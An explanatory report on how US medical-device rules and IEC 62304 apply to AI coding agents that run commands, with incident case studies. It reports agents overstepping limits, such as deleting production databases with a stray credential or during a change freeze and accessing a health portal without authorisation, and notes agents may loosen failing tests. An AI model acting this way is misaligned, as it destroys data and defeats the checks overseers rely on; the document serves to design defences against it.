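# Assurance requirements for AI coding agents that run commands in safety-critical environments

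## What coding agents do, and where their commands take effect

An AI coding agent is a program that writes software and runs commands in repeated steps towards a goal that a person has set. It consists of an AI model, which generates text, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, which passes it information, runs its commands and enforces limits on them. A command is an instruction that a computer's shell, a database or a device interface executes, and it can change the state of whatever executes it. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor are well-known coding agents.

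Failures in medical devices, medicines, industrial control systems, cars and aircraft can injure or kill people. Regulators and standards bodies have long required companies in these industries to produce evidence that their software is fit for use and that they can trust the tools used to develop it. Nearly all of those rules assume that a tool behaves the same way every time. A coding agent, however, can issue different commands when given the same request twice, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. How much evidence a company should need before it lets an agent run commands depends first on what those commands can affect.

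### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder the agent is working in.
2. The model generates a response. This is either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
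3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which generates its next response.
5. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. No one scripts the order of these steps in advance. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the user may read none of them.

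*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) states that the model can only propose a command, which other software, the harness, then runs. This division matters for assurance because the harness is conventional code, so an engineer can inspect it and test that it refuses a forbidden command every time. A rule written into the prompt is not enforced in this way, because it is only more text for the model to take into account. Codex uses both methods. According to Bolin, the harness tells the model in the prompt which folders it may write to and when to ask for permission, and it also confines shell commands to a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents them from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

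The model may also work from incomplete information. When a command produces very long output, the system that Xu and colleagues describe keeps the beginning and the end and cuts the middle. When a session runs long, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start may get lost. An engineer who opens a session with "never write to the controller on line 3" therefore cannot assume that the sentence is still in the prompt four hours later. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. This addresses the loss of instructions, but the rule is still only text and cannot itself block a command.

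### How a command differs from a suggested line of code

Suppose an engineer wants to clear trial measurements out of a calibration database. An older AI tool, of the kind that completes code as a programmer types, suggests this line for a clean-up script:

`DELETE FROM readings WHERE bench = 'trial';`

Suppose a line of code deletes every database row labelled "trial". While the line is only saved in a file, the engineer has time to remember that one bench kept that label for a week after real calibration work had begun on it, so some of those rows may hold real calibration data. A coding agent can run the same line directly on the database and delete the rows before anyone has read it.

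Whether a change can be undone depends on what received the command. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind changes, but only those the agent makes with its editing tools. Anthropic notes that rewinding will not restore a file that a shell command altered or deleted, and that the feature does not cover databases or deployed systems.

Whether an agent's mistake in a database can be undone depends partly on the database system. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested agents built on small open-weight models on tasks containing hazards, across nine database and data-storage systems and 9,468 trials. With default settings, the agents caused no permanent loss of protected rows in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused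 permanent loss in 15% of trials. The 15% figure somewhat overstates the danger to original data, because more than half of all the losses involved only a backup copy of one table, and the test set-up had purged a MySQL log that might have rebuilt the rows.

An agent's commands can also take effect outside the project folder. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), points out that commands can start services and act on remote machines. Claude Code can run any command that its user could. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of these, 39% were deletions, and 42% did harm outside the project. The speed of agents makes this worse. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

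### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took about nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also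 authorised deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single web request, erasing the data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

Railway's description of the credential matches Crane's. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist, such as ones limited to a single project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Smith (2026) later wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud service. That account relies on an interview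 with the head of a firm that sells credential security, and both companies involved contradict it.

Crane at first believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived at the counters of rental firms that had no record of them. Railway then recovered the data from its own backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, says Crane confirmed it on Monday. Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them. The older interface that the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added the same one there.

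Much of the press coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, which it produced when Crane asked for an explanation. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, not a log of what produced the command. The rule that the agent quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands. Git is the program that tracks versions of source code, so the rule as worded did not cover a request to a hosting company. A reviewer would also have learned little from the request, which identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not indicate that it held production data.

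Kaya and colleagues compare the PocketOS deletion with two earlier ones. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that tears down cloud infrastructure, using an outdated record of what existed, and deleted a production database along with its automated snapshots. In all three cases written instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because a copy or a rollback was out of the agent's reach. Their experiments also suggest that agents will sometimes use a stray credential they find. They planted an administrator's password in an application table, and agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them a request. But one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found one.

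### Incidents nearer to safety-critical work

PocketOS was not a safety-critical system. Because of the deletion, its customers lost bookings and spent a weekend on manual work, and nobody was put at risk of injury. A deletion could happen in the same way at a hospital or a plant, but this case is no evidence of how often that would happen or what would result.

Health care has had incidents with AI agents, but in the two best-known ones no coding agent's command harmed anyone's care. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how in 2024 a transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, then emailed a summary with details of seven patients to 65 people. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was looking up Australian health spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health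 insurance scheme, and reportedly wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Services Australia, the agency responsible, did not hear of the intrusion until 10 September, almost three months later.

Exposure to AI agents is growing. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials that Bettelheim cites, 28% said their organisation already used agents in production, and 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without the IT department's formal approval. The second figure calls for some caution because the security company Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells products for this problem.

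Public collections of incidents cannot show how often coding agents fail. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events, of which 92 were failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those 92 did real harm. They warn against treating such shares as failure rates, because the catalogue holds only what somebody chose to disclose. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) has the same limitation because it draws on problem reports that users filed on GitHub. Nearly 60% of those incidents were rated high or critical in severity and 31.1% involved data loss, but people seldom file a report about a session that went well. Device makers and hospitals may also be slower than start-up founders to disclose a failure, because they have legal risks and patients to consider, so a lack of public reports from those settings offers little reassurance.

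### Four places where a command can take effect

A command in a safety-critical company can take effect in four kinds of places, and this distinction is useful for assurance. One involves the quality system, the procedures and records a manufacturer uses to control how it designs, makes and monitors its products.

| Where the command takes effect | Example | How an error could reach a person |
|---|---|---|
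| Files that become part of a product | The agent updates a software library that an infusion pump's dosing code uses | The pump ships with a fault in the dose calculation |
| Tests and analyses that judge the product | The agent loosens the pass limit in a braking test | A defect that the test would have caught goes out with the car |
| Production and quality-system software and records | The agent rewrites entries in a database of sterilisation results | Staff release a batch that is not sterile |
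| Live equipment | The agent writes a new temperature setting to a running reactor's controller | The reactor overheats |

The places differ mainly in what can still stop an error before it causes harm. A bad change to a product file must still pass review and testing. A bad change to a test is more insidious because it leaves the product untouched but weakens a check meant to catch other people's mistakes. A wrong value in production records can look exactly like a right one, and staff may act on it within hours. On live equipment, an error may cause harm immediately.

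It is often impossible to tell from a command's text which place it will affect. The same copy command can overwrite a scratch file or a released version of a device's software, depending on the folder. A stored credential can also give an agent access to another place. At PocketOS, the work began in a test environment and ended in production records. On a factory network, an agent running a test script could use a password left in a configuration file to reach a controller.

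### Verification, validation, tool qualification, and the force of the rules

Verification means checking that the output of a step meets the requirements set for that step. Validation means showing with evidence that software or a system is fit for its intended use. For example, an infusion pump may be required to sound an alarm within five seconds of a blockage. Measuring the delay is verification, and finding out whether nurses on a noisy ward notice the alarm is part of validation. A pump can pass verification and fail validation if the requirement didn't account for the noise.

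Tool qualification means producing evidence that people can trust a software tool for a stated use in safety-related development. The evidence concerns the tool rather than the product, for example whether a test program reliably reports failures. With a coding agent, it is not obvious what counts as the tool. Bin and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends jointly on the model, the harness, the interface between them, and the environment in which the commands run. Evidence about the model alone would therefore not cover the other three.

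The documents that impose these duties differ in how strictly they bind a company. A regulation is law, and a company that breaks it can face penalties or lose the right to sell its product. A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a body such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is binding only where a regulation, contract or customer requires it, but following it is often the easiest way to satisfy the law. A guidance document explains how a regulator thinks companies can comply with a regulation. A company may generally choose another method, but must then persuade the regulator that it works.

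## Validating agents used in medical device production and quality systems

Medical device makers depend on a lot of software that never goes into a device, such as programs that control sterilisers, compare test results with release limits or store customer complaints. US law requires them to validate this software. The same requirement can apply to an agent that does some of this work or changes the software that does it.

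### Where the duty comes from

The validation duty comes from Part 820 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 820). The current text, in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), requires makers of finished devices to document a quality management system that complies with ISO 13485:2016, an international standard written for this industry. If a company breaches the regulation, its device is legally "adulterated", and regulators can act against both the device and the person responsible.

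The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces Part 820, issued the regulation's current text on 2 February 2024, and it took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA removed most of the old wording, including the section on production software. But its *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) states that the agency is keeping the regulation's scope.

According to ISO's *Medical device software* (2017), a technical report on software validation, three subclauses of ISO 13485 cover software used in the quality management system (4.1.6), in production and service provision (7.5.6), and in monitoring and measurement (7.6). Subclause 4.1.6, as quoted in Greenlight Guru's *Understanding the New Requirements for QMS Software Validation in ISO 13485:2016* (2018), requires a company to validate the software before first using it and, "as appropriate, after changes to such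 software or its application". The effort must be proportionate to the risk, and the company must keep records of the validation.

The words "or its application" mean that a company may have to validate an agent again when staff start using it for a new task, even if the software hasn't changed. For example, the company might validate an agent for drafting test scripts, and an engineer might later use it to clean up the complaints database.

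### The FDA's guidance

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives nonbinding recommendations for meeting this duty. It came out on 3 February 2026, the day after the new Part 820 took effect, and replaced a version from September 2025. The FDA says companies can apply its framework to AI and machine-learning tools. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that this was one of the additions to the earlier draft, but that the agency had not addressed some commenters' concerns about validating certain kinds of tools. None of the guidance's four long worked examples involves AI, so a company using an agent has to reason by analogy.

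The guidance does not cover the device's own software functions, such as an infusion pump's dosing code. Companies use other FDA guidance and the standard IEC 62304 for those functions. An agent that works on dosing code may still need validation as a tool, because ISO's technical report applies to any software used in designing a device.

### Intended use

A company first defines what it intends to use the software for. The FDA recommends doing this separately for each feature or function, because one program can do several jobs that carry different risks. For example, recording the time and temperature readings from a curing process in a spreadsheet carries little risk, so assessing the vendor and installing the program correctly may be enough. If the company adds a formula that calculates statistics from those readings to monitor the process, it may need to validate the formula as well.

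Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent with shell access has no manual that lists its functions, so the company has to write down the intended uses itself.

The company then decides whether each use of the software is part of production or the quality system. Software has a direct use if it automates production, inspection or testing, if it processes production data, or if it maintains a quality record. It has a supporting use if, for example, it is a development tool that tests or monitors such software. Companies must validate both kinds, but supporting software often carries less risk and so needs less validation. This requirement does not cover software used for email, accounting or general infrastructure.

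The FDA also does not count some programming tools as part of the quality system. In one of its examples, a developer uses a debugger to step through the code of a system that manages corrective and preventive actions, a company's formal process for dealing with the causes of quality problems. The FDA excludes the debugger because the developer removes all its content before the system goes into use. The same argument is convincing for a coding agent only if the agent just reads and explains code. Any code an agent writes stays in the system, and the commands it runs may change other things.

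### High process risk

For each in-scope use, the company lists the reasonably foreseeable failures, which the FDA distinguishes from likely ones. A power cut may be unlikely on any given day, but a company should foresee one over the life of a production system. This test is useful for agents because it doesn't require failure rates, and nobody has good figures for those. After the deletions at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, a company would struggle to argue that an agent deleting a live database is unforeseeable.

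Next the company asks what each failure could lead to. A function poses a high process risk if its failure may cause "a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety". The FDA's examples include software that:

- maintains a temperature or pressure essential to the device's safety
- decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review
- adjusts a process automatically from monitoring data, without anyone being aware of it
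- produces instructions that patients need to operate the device safely

Software that only collects data for people to review, or routes corrective-action tasks between them, is generally not high process risk.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in whether a person checks the result. In both, a manufacturer's planning system automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In the first, a qualified person checks the materials before use and should reject any wrong ones, so the manufacturer rates the process risk as intermediate rather than high. In the second, the system also automates the check, and no qualified person looks at the materials before use. The wrong material could then end up in a device, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

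The human check lowers the risk for reasons that don't always apply to agents. The qualified person examines the actual materials, rather than the software's account of them, before they can do any harm. An engineer who approves an agent's command sees only the command's text, which would have revealed little in the PocketOS case.

Another FDA example is closer to what coding agents do. A tool records how users interact with a production system and generates test scripts from the recordings. The manufacturer uses these scripts to test later changes to the system's interface. If the tool fails, software updates may be late. The manufacturer rates the risk as low because the tool runs in a separate test environment.

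### Applying the test to an agent's commands

Applying the FDA's definitions to some plausible agent commands gives these results:

| What the agent's command does | High process risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs defect data from a read-only copy, for monitoring | No | Other controls keep defective products from leaving, and the original data cannot change |
| Generates test scripts in a separate environment | No | A failure delays software updates |
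| Does the same where a configuration file holds a production password | Possibly | The environment is no longer truly separate |
| Changes the limit at which an inspection program rejects parts, with no one reviewing the change | Yes | Defective parts could pass |
| Changes a steriliser's temperature setting | Yes | The device may not be sterile |

A company has to decide on the risk class in advance, but an agent chooses its commands as it works. The agent in the second row could issue the command in the last row if it had the access. The safest approach is therefore to classify an agent by the most harmful command its permissions allow, whatever its assigned task. A company that wants the low rating of the test-script generator has to make production systems unreachable from the agent's environment, since telling the agent to avoid them is not enough.

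The FDA asks about foreseeable failures, not every conceivable one. A company has only a weak argument at present that its agent would never go looking for a password, because agents have used stray credentials both in experiments and in the PocketOS case. Treating an agent as high risk is therefore reasonable for now, even though database administrators can also delete production records and companies don't treat everything they do as high risk.

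For devices that need the FDA's premarket approval, the risk class also affects what a company has to tell the agency. The company generally has to submit a 30-day notice for a change to production software that may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, but it may report other changes in an annual report. The FDA contrasts a manufacturing system that tracks workflow with one that automatically adjusts critical temperatures and pressures. An agent with write access to a system that adjusts these settings could make a change that requires notice in a few seconds, without anyone in the regulatory department knowing.

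### Tests and records

The FDA lets the company choose its tests but expects more evidence where the risk is higher. For high process risk, it suggests scripted testing, in which testers follow written cases with expected results, possibly combined with unscripted testing. For lower risks, unscripted testing may be enough. For example, a tester might draw on experience of past failures to try to break the software.

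One of the FDA's high-risk examples is a function that prompts staff to consider a recall when they find a defect in products that have already shipped. The manufacturer writes a detailed test script and repeats tests in various scenarios to show that the function works reliably. Repetition is more important for an agent because its commands can vary from run to run. The FDA does not specify how many repeats are enough.

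Companies can test less if other controls would catch a failure, such as verifying every output of the process. They can also draw on the vendor's work. In one example, the vendor of an online project-management system that updates automatically agrees to supply a summary of each change and its test results. The manufacturer then assesses how the change affects its intended use of the system and does its own testing where needed. A company whose agent relies on an outside AI provider would need similar information each time the provider changed the model.

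The record should contain the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, and who did the testing and when. The FDA gives a sample record for "Spreadsheet X, Version 1.2". In that example, the tester typed text into a field meant for numbers and caused an error, so the company restricted the field to numbers and tested again. For an agent, the version line would need to cover the model, the harness, the standing instructions, the tools and the permissions.

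The FDA prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots and paper. A harness's log of the commands it ran is good evidence of this kind, but an agent's own summary of its work, like the PocketOS "confession", is not.

### Backups and user accounts

The FDA generally does not require companies to validate infrastructure, and it gives user authentication and backup as examples. This is reasonable for conventional software, since a general backup program has no effect on how a company makes a catheter. But an agent asked to free up disk space could delete the only copies of the company's sterilisation records, and one asked to fix a log-in problem could let every employee edit them. If the company describes these tasks as IT maintenance, it could conclude that the agent, like the backup program, does not need validation.

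The exclusion covers only infrastructure that is not specific to production or the quality system. The FDA counts cloud storage as a direct use once it holds quality records. By the same reasoning, a backup system used only to protect quality records should arguably be in scope too, though the FDA does not address that case.

ISO's technical report gives stronger grounds for including the agent. It treats the loss of records that regulators require as a risk separate from harm to people. It also advises companies to treat software as in scope when they are unsure, and an agent that can delete quality records is at least a borderline case.

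A company can also deal with the problem when it validates the system that holds the records. The FDA expects the risk analysis for that system to cover security, data integrity and data storage, so the company should list destruction of the backups by an agent as a foreseeable failure. The best control is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot access, which protects the records better than any amount of testing the agent and costs much less.

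### Validating the whole system

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, argues that ISO 13485 requires companies to validate the computerised system, of which the language model is only one part. It rejects the argument that companies need not try because nobody can validate a language model. The company has to define what the system consists of, including its prompts, reference documents, model and settings, then document each version and approve changes. This applies whether the company or an AI provider operates the system.

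The institute's answer to non-determinism is to compare the system with the best existing alternative. If people now do the task, the system has to be as consistent, complete and correct as people are. Two experts may classify the same customer complaint differently, so a company cannot reasonably demand perfect consistency from a model. If conventional software already does the task reproducibly and correctly, however, varying results are unacceptable. (The draft EU Annex 22 on AI in medicines manufacturing also deals with this kind of variation.)

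By the institute's standard, an agent should not copy records from one database to another by issuing commands as it goes, because an ordinary script can do this the same way every time. The agent could instead write the script, and the company could then review it, test it on a copy of the data and run it.

The institute also argues that a company need not validate a system if it fully verifies the results. It concedes that subclause 4.1.6 contains no such exception, but infers one from the rules on validating production processes. Generated product code can qualify for this exception because compilers, reviews and tests will examine it, though the institute recommends validation if a company has a model write critical algorithms. Test code is a borderline case. A system that generates test plans needs validation, because a missing test case is hard to notice and lets defects through. The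 institute warns that developers who are used to good generated code check it less carefully, and recommends that companies provide training and require concrete review results.

The FDA lets companies reduce their validation effort where later checks verify the output, but it does not say that these checks remove the duty to validate. A short validation record is therefore safer than none, and it takes little work for low-risk uses.

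Full verification is also harder with an agent than with a chatbot. The institute's examples are mostly text or analysis that a model returns, such as code, a procedure or a literature review, and a person can check all of it. An agent may run 200 commands to produce a changed file, and a reviewer who checks every line of that file still won't know whether one of the commands altered a shared database or switched off a test. The exception can only cover effects that someone checks, so it works best when the agent runs in a sandbox and only the file leaves it.

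Open-ended use is a more serious problem for the institute's argument. ISO's technical report states that companies cannot validate software unless they have sufficiently defined its intended use, including its boundaries within the process and all its interfaces with other software. For a general-purpose agent with a shell, the intended use is whatever an engineer asks it to do, and the interfaces include every program on the machine. The institute accepts that risks are harder to assess for a system that takes any prompt than for one that takes only structured data. It correctly identifies what a company should validate, but that does not make it possible to validate a general-purpose agent.

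Validation works much better for an agent with a narrow job. Suppose an agent may read a copy of the complaints database, flag complaints that might involve a safety problem, and write the list to one folder. The Johner Institute suggests testing such a system on several hundred complaints classified by several people, with some complaints classified more than once to show how much people disagree. It recommends measuring sensitivity, the share of safety-related complaints that the system finds, instead of overall accuracy. If 2 complaints in 100 concern safety, a system that flags nothing is 98% accurate but misses both.

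The company also has to show that the agent cannot do anything else. Conventional testing can show this, because the harness and database permissions enforce the limits. A company with five uses for an agent could validate five configurations, each with its own permissions, and keep general-purpose agents out of production and quality systems.

### Electronic records and signatures

Companies that use agents to write quality records must also comply with 21 CFR Part 11, which sets out when the FDA will accept electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, so it generally covers any document, such as a complaint file, that Part 820 requires and a company keeps electronically.

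The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* applies when the people responsible for the records also control access to the system. The company must limit access to authorised individuals and check that each has the authority to alter a record or perform the operation. It must also keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of actions that create, modify or delete records, and changes must not obscure previously recorded information.

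The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), which is still in force, says the agency will not normally enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. The FDA still enforces the access limits, authority checks and signature rules. In 2026, it made clear that its leniency on validation does not extend to device makers' separate duty to validate software under ISO 13485. The 2003 guidance also describes audit trails as particularly appropriate where users routinely create, modify or delete regulated records.

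An agent can undermine an audit trail in two ways. If it runs under an engineer's account, the trail will attribute the agent's changes to the engineer. And if the records application writes the trail, a command sent directly to the application's database may change a record without leaving an entry. A company can avoid both problems by giving the agent its own account and allowing it to change records only through the application.

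The rules for electronic signatures are stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), each signature must be unique to one person, and only that person may use it. An agent can therefore prepare a batch record for approval but cannot sign it. A signature that does not rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. After the first signing in a session, one component is enough, but it must be one that only the signer can use. The company must also ensure that nobody else can use such a signature without at least two people colluding, so storing a manager's signing password where an agent can read it is a problem even if the agent never uses it.

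If a company relies on the harness's command log to show that its agent remains fit for use, Part 11 would generally apply to that log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. According to the FDA, Part 11 does not apply to routine activity logs that a company does not need as evidence of validation.

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had failed to review these documents properly. If it resumes production and uses AI agents for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear their output. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the letter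 was the agency's fourth to mention AI.

The FDA's letter concerned drug rules, and agents that wrote documents rather than ran commands. Inspectors had also found problems beyond the company's use of AI, including insects in the facility and products released without microbiological testing. When they pointed out that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, it replied that its AI agent had not mentioned the requirement. The FDA did not accept this excuse and cited it as an example of overreliance on AI.

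## Controlling what an agent contributes to medical device software

An agent that edits an infusion pump's dosing code can put a fault into the device. The main standard for such code is IEC 62304, which covers the development and maintenance of software that is a medical device or part of one. ISO and the IEC prepared it together and published it in 2006, and the IEC amended it in 2015.

The FDA recognises the amended version of IEC 62304, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The EU has not harmonised that version, so following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law, but the Johner Institute regards it as the state of the art. The standard does not cover validation or final release, so a company that follows it must still show separately that the finished device is fit for use.

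### Safety classes

The company assigns its software to one of three classes, depending on the worst harm that a failure could lead to:

- Class A: no injury or damage to health is possible
- Class B: a non-serious injury is possible
- Class C: death or serious injury is possible

Protection outside the software can lower its safety class. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* gives the example of software that is in class A because independent hardware controls all its hazardous outputs. But when choosing a class, the company has to assume that the software will fail. It therefore can't claim a lower class on the grounds that its agent makes few mistakes, and using an agent doesn't raise the class either.

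The required work grows with the class. Companies must specify requirements and control changes for all software. Class B adds an architecture, verification of each software unit (the smallest piece that a company designs and tests separately) and integration testing. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit. These are the provisions that matter most for an agent, with the classes listed in OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*:

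| Clause | Classes | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.4 | C | Plan its development standards, methods and tools |
| 5.1.10 | B, C | Control supporting items, such as tools and settings |
| 5.1.11 | B, C | Put items under configuration control before verifying them |
| 5.5.2, 5.5.3, 5.5.5 | B, C | Set a verification process and acceptance criteria for units, and verify them |
| 5.5.4 | C | Apply additional acceptance criteria to units |
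| 8.1.2 | A, B, C | Identify third-party software |
| 5.3.3, 5.3.4, 7.1.3 | B, C | Specify what third-party software must do and what it needs to run, and evaluate its published faults |
| 8.2 | A, B, C | Approve, implement, verify and trace changes |

One device can contain software of different safety classes. LDRA's *IEC 62304 (Medical Device Software Compliance)* (2023) reproduces the standard's example, in which a company splits a class C system so that one part has only limited safety implications. A company might reasonably give an agent more freedom in that part. However, an agent that can write to the whole code repository can edit both parts, even if they are kept separate inside the device, so the company also needs permissions that keep the agent out of the critical folders.

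### Editing a source file

Suppose the pump's software is in class C and an engineer asks an agent to make the blockage alarm sound sooner. The company first has to approve a change request and analyse how the change could affect safety. The agent then finds that the alarm shares a timer with the dosing routine, so it edits the timer too. The approved request covered only the alarm, and nobody has analysed how a faster timer would affect the dose.

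As with risk classification, the company has to decide in advance what the agent would otherwise decide as it works. The harness can help by letting the agent write only to the files named in the request. If the agent needs to write to another file, an engineer can extend the request and repeat the safety analysis.

The agent may also rewrite a function minutes after testing it, so a passing result may no longer apply to the current code. Clause 5.1.11 addresses this by requiring configuration control before verification. In practice, the company saves an identified version of the code in Git and runs the official tests on that version. The agent's earlier test runs are useful for development but do not count as verification.

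Many software teams already have a suitable procedure. A developer works on a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the shared version. OpenRegulatory, which publishes document templates for device makers, uses pull requests as evidence of unit implementation and the automated tests that run on them as evidence of unit verification. An agent can follow the same procedure, provided that it cannot approve its own pull request.

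The files that define the automated tests often sit in the same repository as the product code, so an agent that cannot get a test to pass may change the test. Companies should therefore require separate approval for any change to tests or acceptance criteria. This is especially important in class C, where units have to meet additional criteria, for example on initializing variables. The Johner Institute considers these additional criteria dated, because programming languages have changed a great deal since they were written.

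### Installing a package

Suppose an agent working on a program that displays heart traces installs a package to smooth the signal. Under IEC 62304, the package is SOUP, or software of unknown provenance. This term covers generally available software not developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records.

The company has to identify every SOUP item, whatever the class. For classes B and C, it also has to specify what the item must do and what hardware and software it requires, and evaluate any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. This work takes time, but an agent can install a package in seconds. The package manager also downloads any other packages that the first one depends on, so a request for one package could add twenty SOUP items to the device.

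The simplest control is to let the agent install packages only from an internal store of versions the company has assessed. The company should also pin the exact version of each package, because each version has its own faults and a package manager may otherwise choose the newest. Packages that the agent installs only for its own work, such as one that plots test results, do not go into the device, so they are not SOUP.

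Code that an agent writes for a particular device does not fit the main part of the SOUP definition, because the company is developing it for that device. A company might still want to treat the code as SOUP, since the SOUP clauses require less work than detailed design and unit verification. The definition arguably does cover a prototype that a doctor generated a year ago without keeping records. But nobody publishes a fault list for such a prototype, so the company would learn very little about it from the usual SOUP evaluation.

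### Changing a compiler flag

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and flags are its settings. Suppose the agent finds that the heart-trace program is too slow and adds the flag `-ffast-math`. This lets GCC, a widely used compiler, take shortcuts with arithmetic, such as assuming that no calculation ever produces an invalid number. GCC may then leave out a check for invalid readings. The check is still in the source code, so an engineer who reviews only the source files will not see the problem.

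For classes B and C only, the company must control such settings (clause 5.1.10) and document how it created the released software (clause 5.8.5). It should handle the new flag like any other change, with an approved request and new tests. It should also keep the build settings in a file that the agent cannot alter without approval, because changing them is an obvious way for an agent to try to fix a slow or failing build.

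### What the standard leaves open

The agent is a tool that can affect the software, so a company should treat it as a supporting item for classes B and C. For class C, the company should also include the agent in its development plan. The company can reuse the version details from the agent's validation record.

Such a record is less useful for an agent than for a compiler. A company that keeps its source code, compiler and settings can normally build the same program again years later, but an agent with the same settings may write different code the next day. The record is still worth keeping because, if a model version turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, the company can find every change that version made.

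IEC 62304 has no rules about AI authors. In the versions now in use, its introduction says that the standard does not specify which part of an organisation must perform a task, only that the organisation completes it. A company can therefore use an agent to write code, but that code has to go through the same activities as any other code. Read literally, the standard would also let one agent write a function, write the tests for it and run them. Passing those tests would be weak evidence that the function is correct, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement can build the same misunderstanding into the tests.

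Assessors judge compliance by inspecting a company's documents and processes. This made more sense when writing a file of test reports took almost as much effort as running the tests. An agent can write a convincing file in an afternoon, so assessors now have more reason to ask for the original test logs.

The standard also has no graded scheme of tool qualification. It requires companies to plan and control certain tools, but it does not set out how much evidence they need before trusting a compiler, a test program or an agent. The duty to validate tools comes from ISO 13485, which leaves the amount of work to the company's assessment of risk. Two manufacturers could therefore collect very different evidence about the same agent and both comply. (Industrial and automotive standards do grade tools.)

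### The draft second edition

The IEC is working on a second edition, after an earlier attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree. The current attempt's first committee draft appeared in 2025 and drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028, and publication perhaps in 2029. The new edition was still a draft on 22 October 2026, when IntuitionLabs last updated its account. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* puts publication as early as late 2026, but people closer to the work give later dates. For now, companies can claim compliance only with the existing edition.

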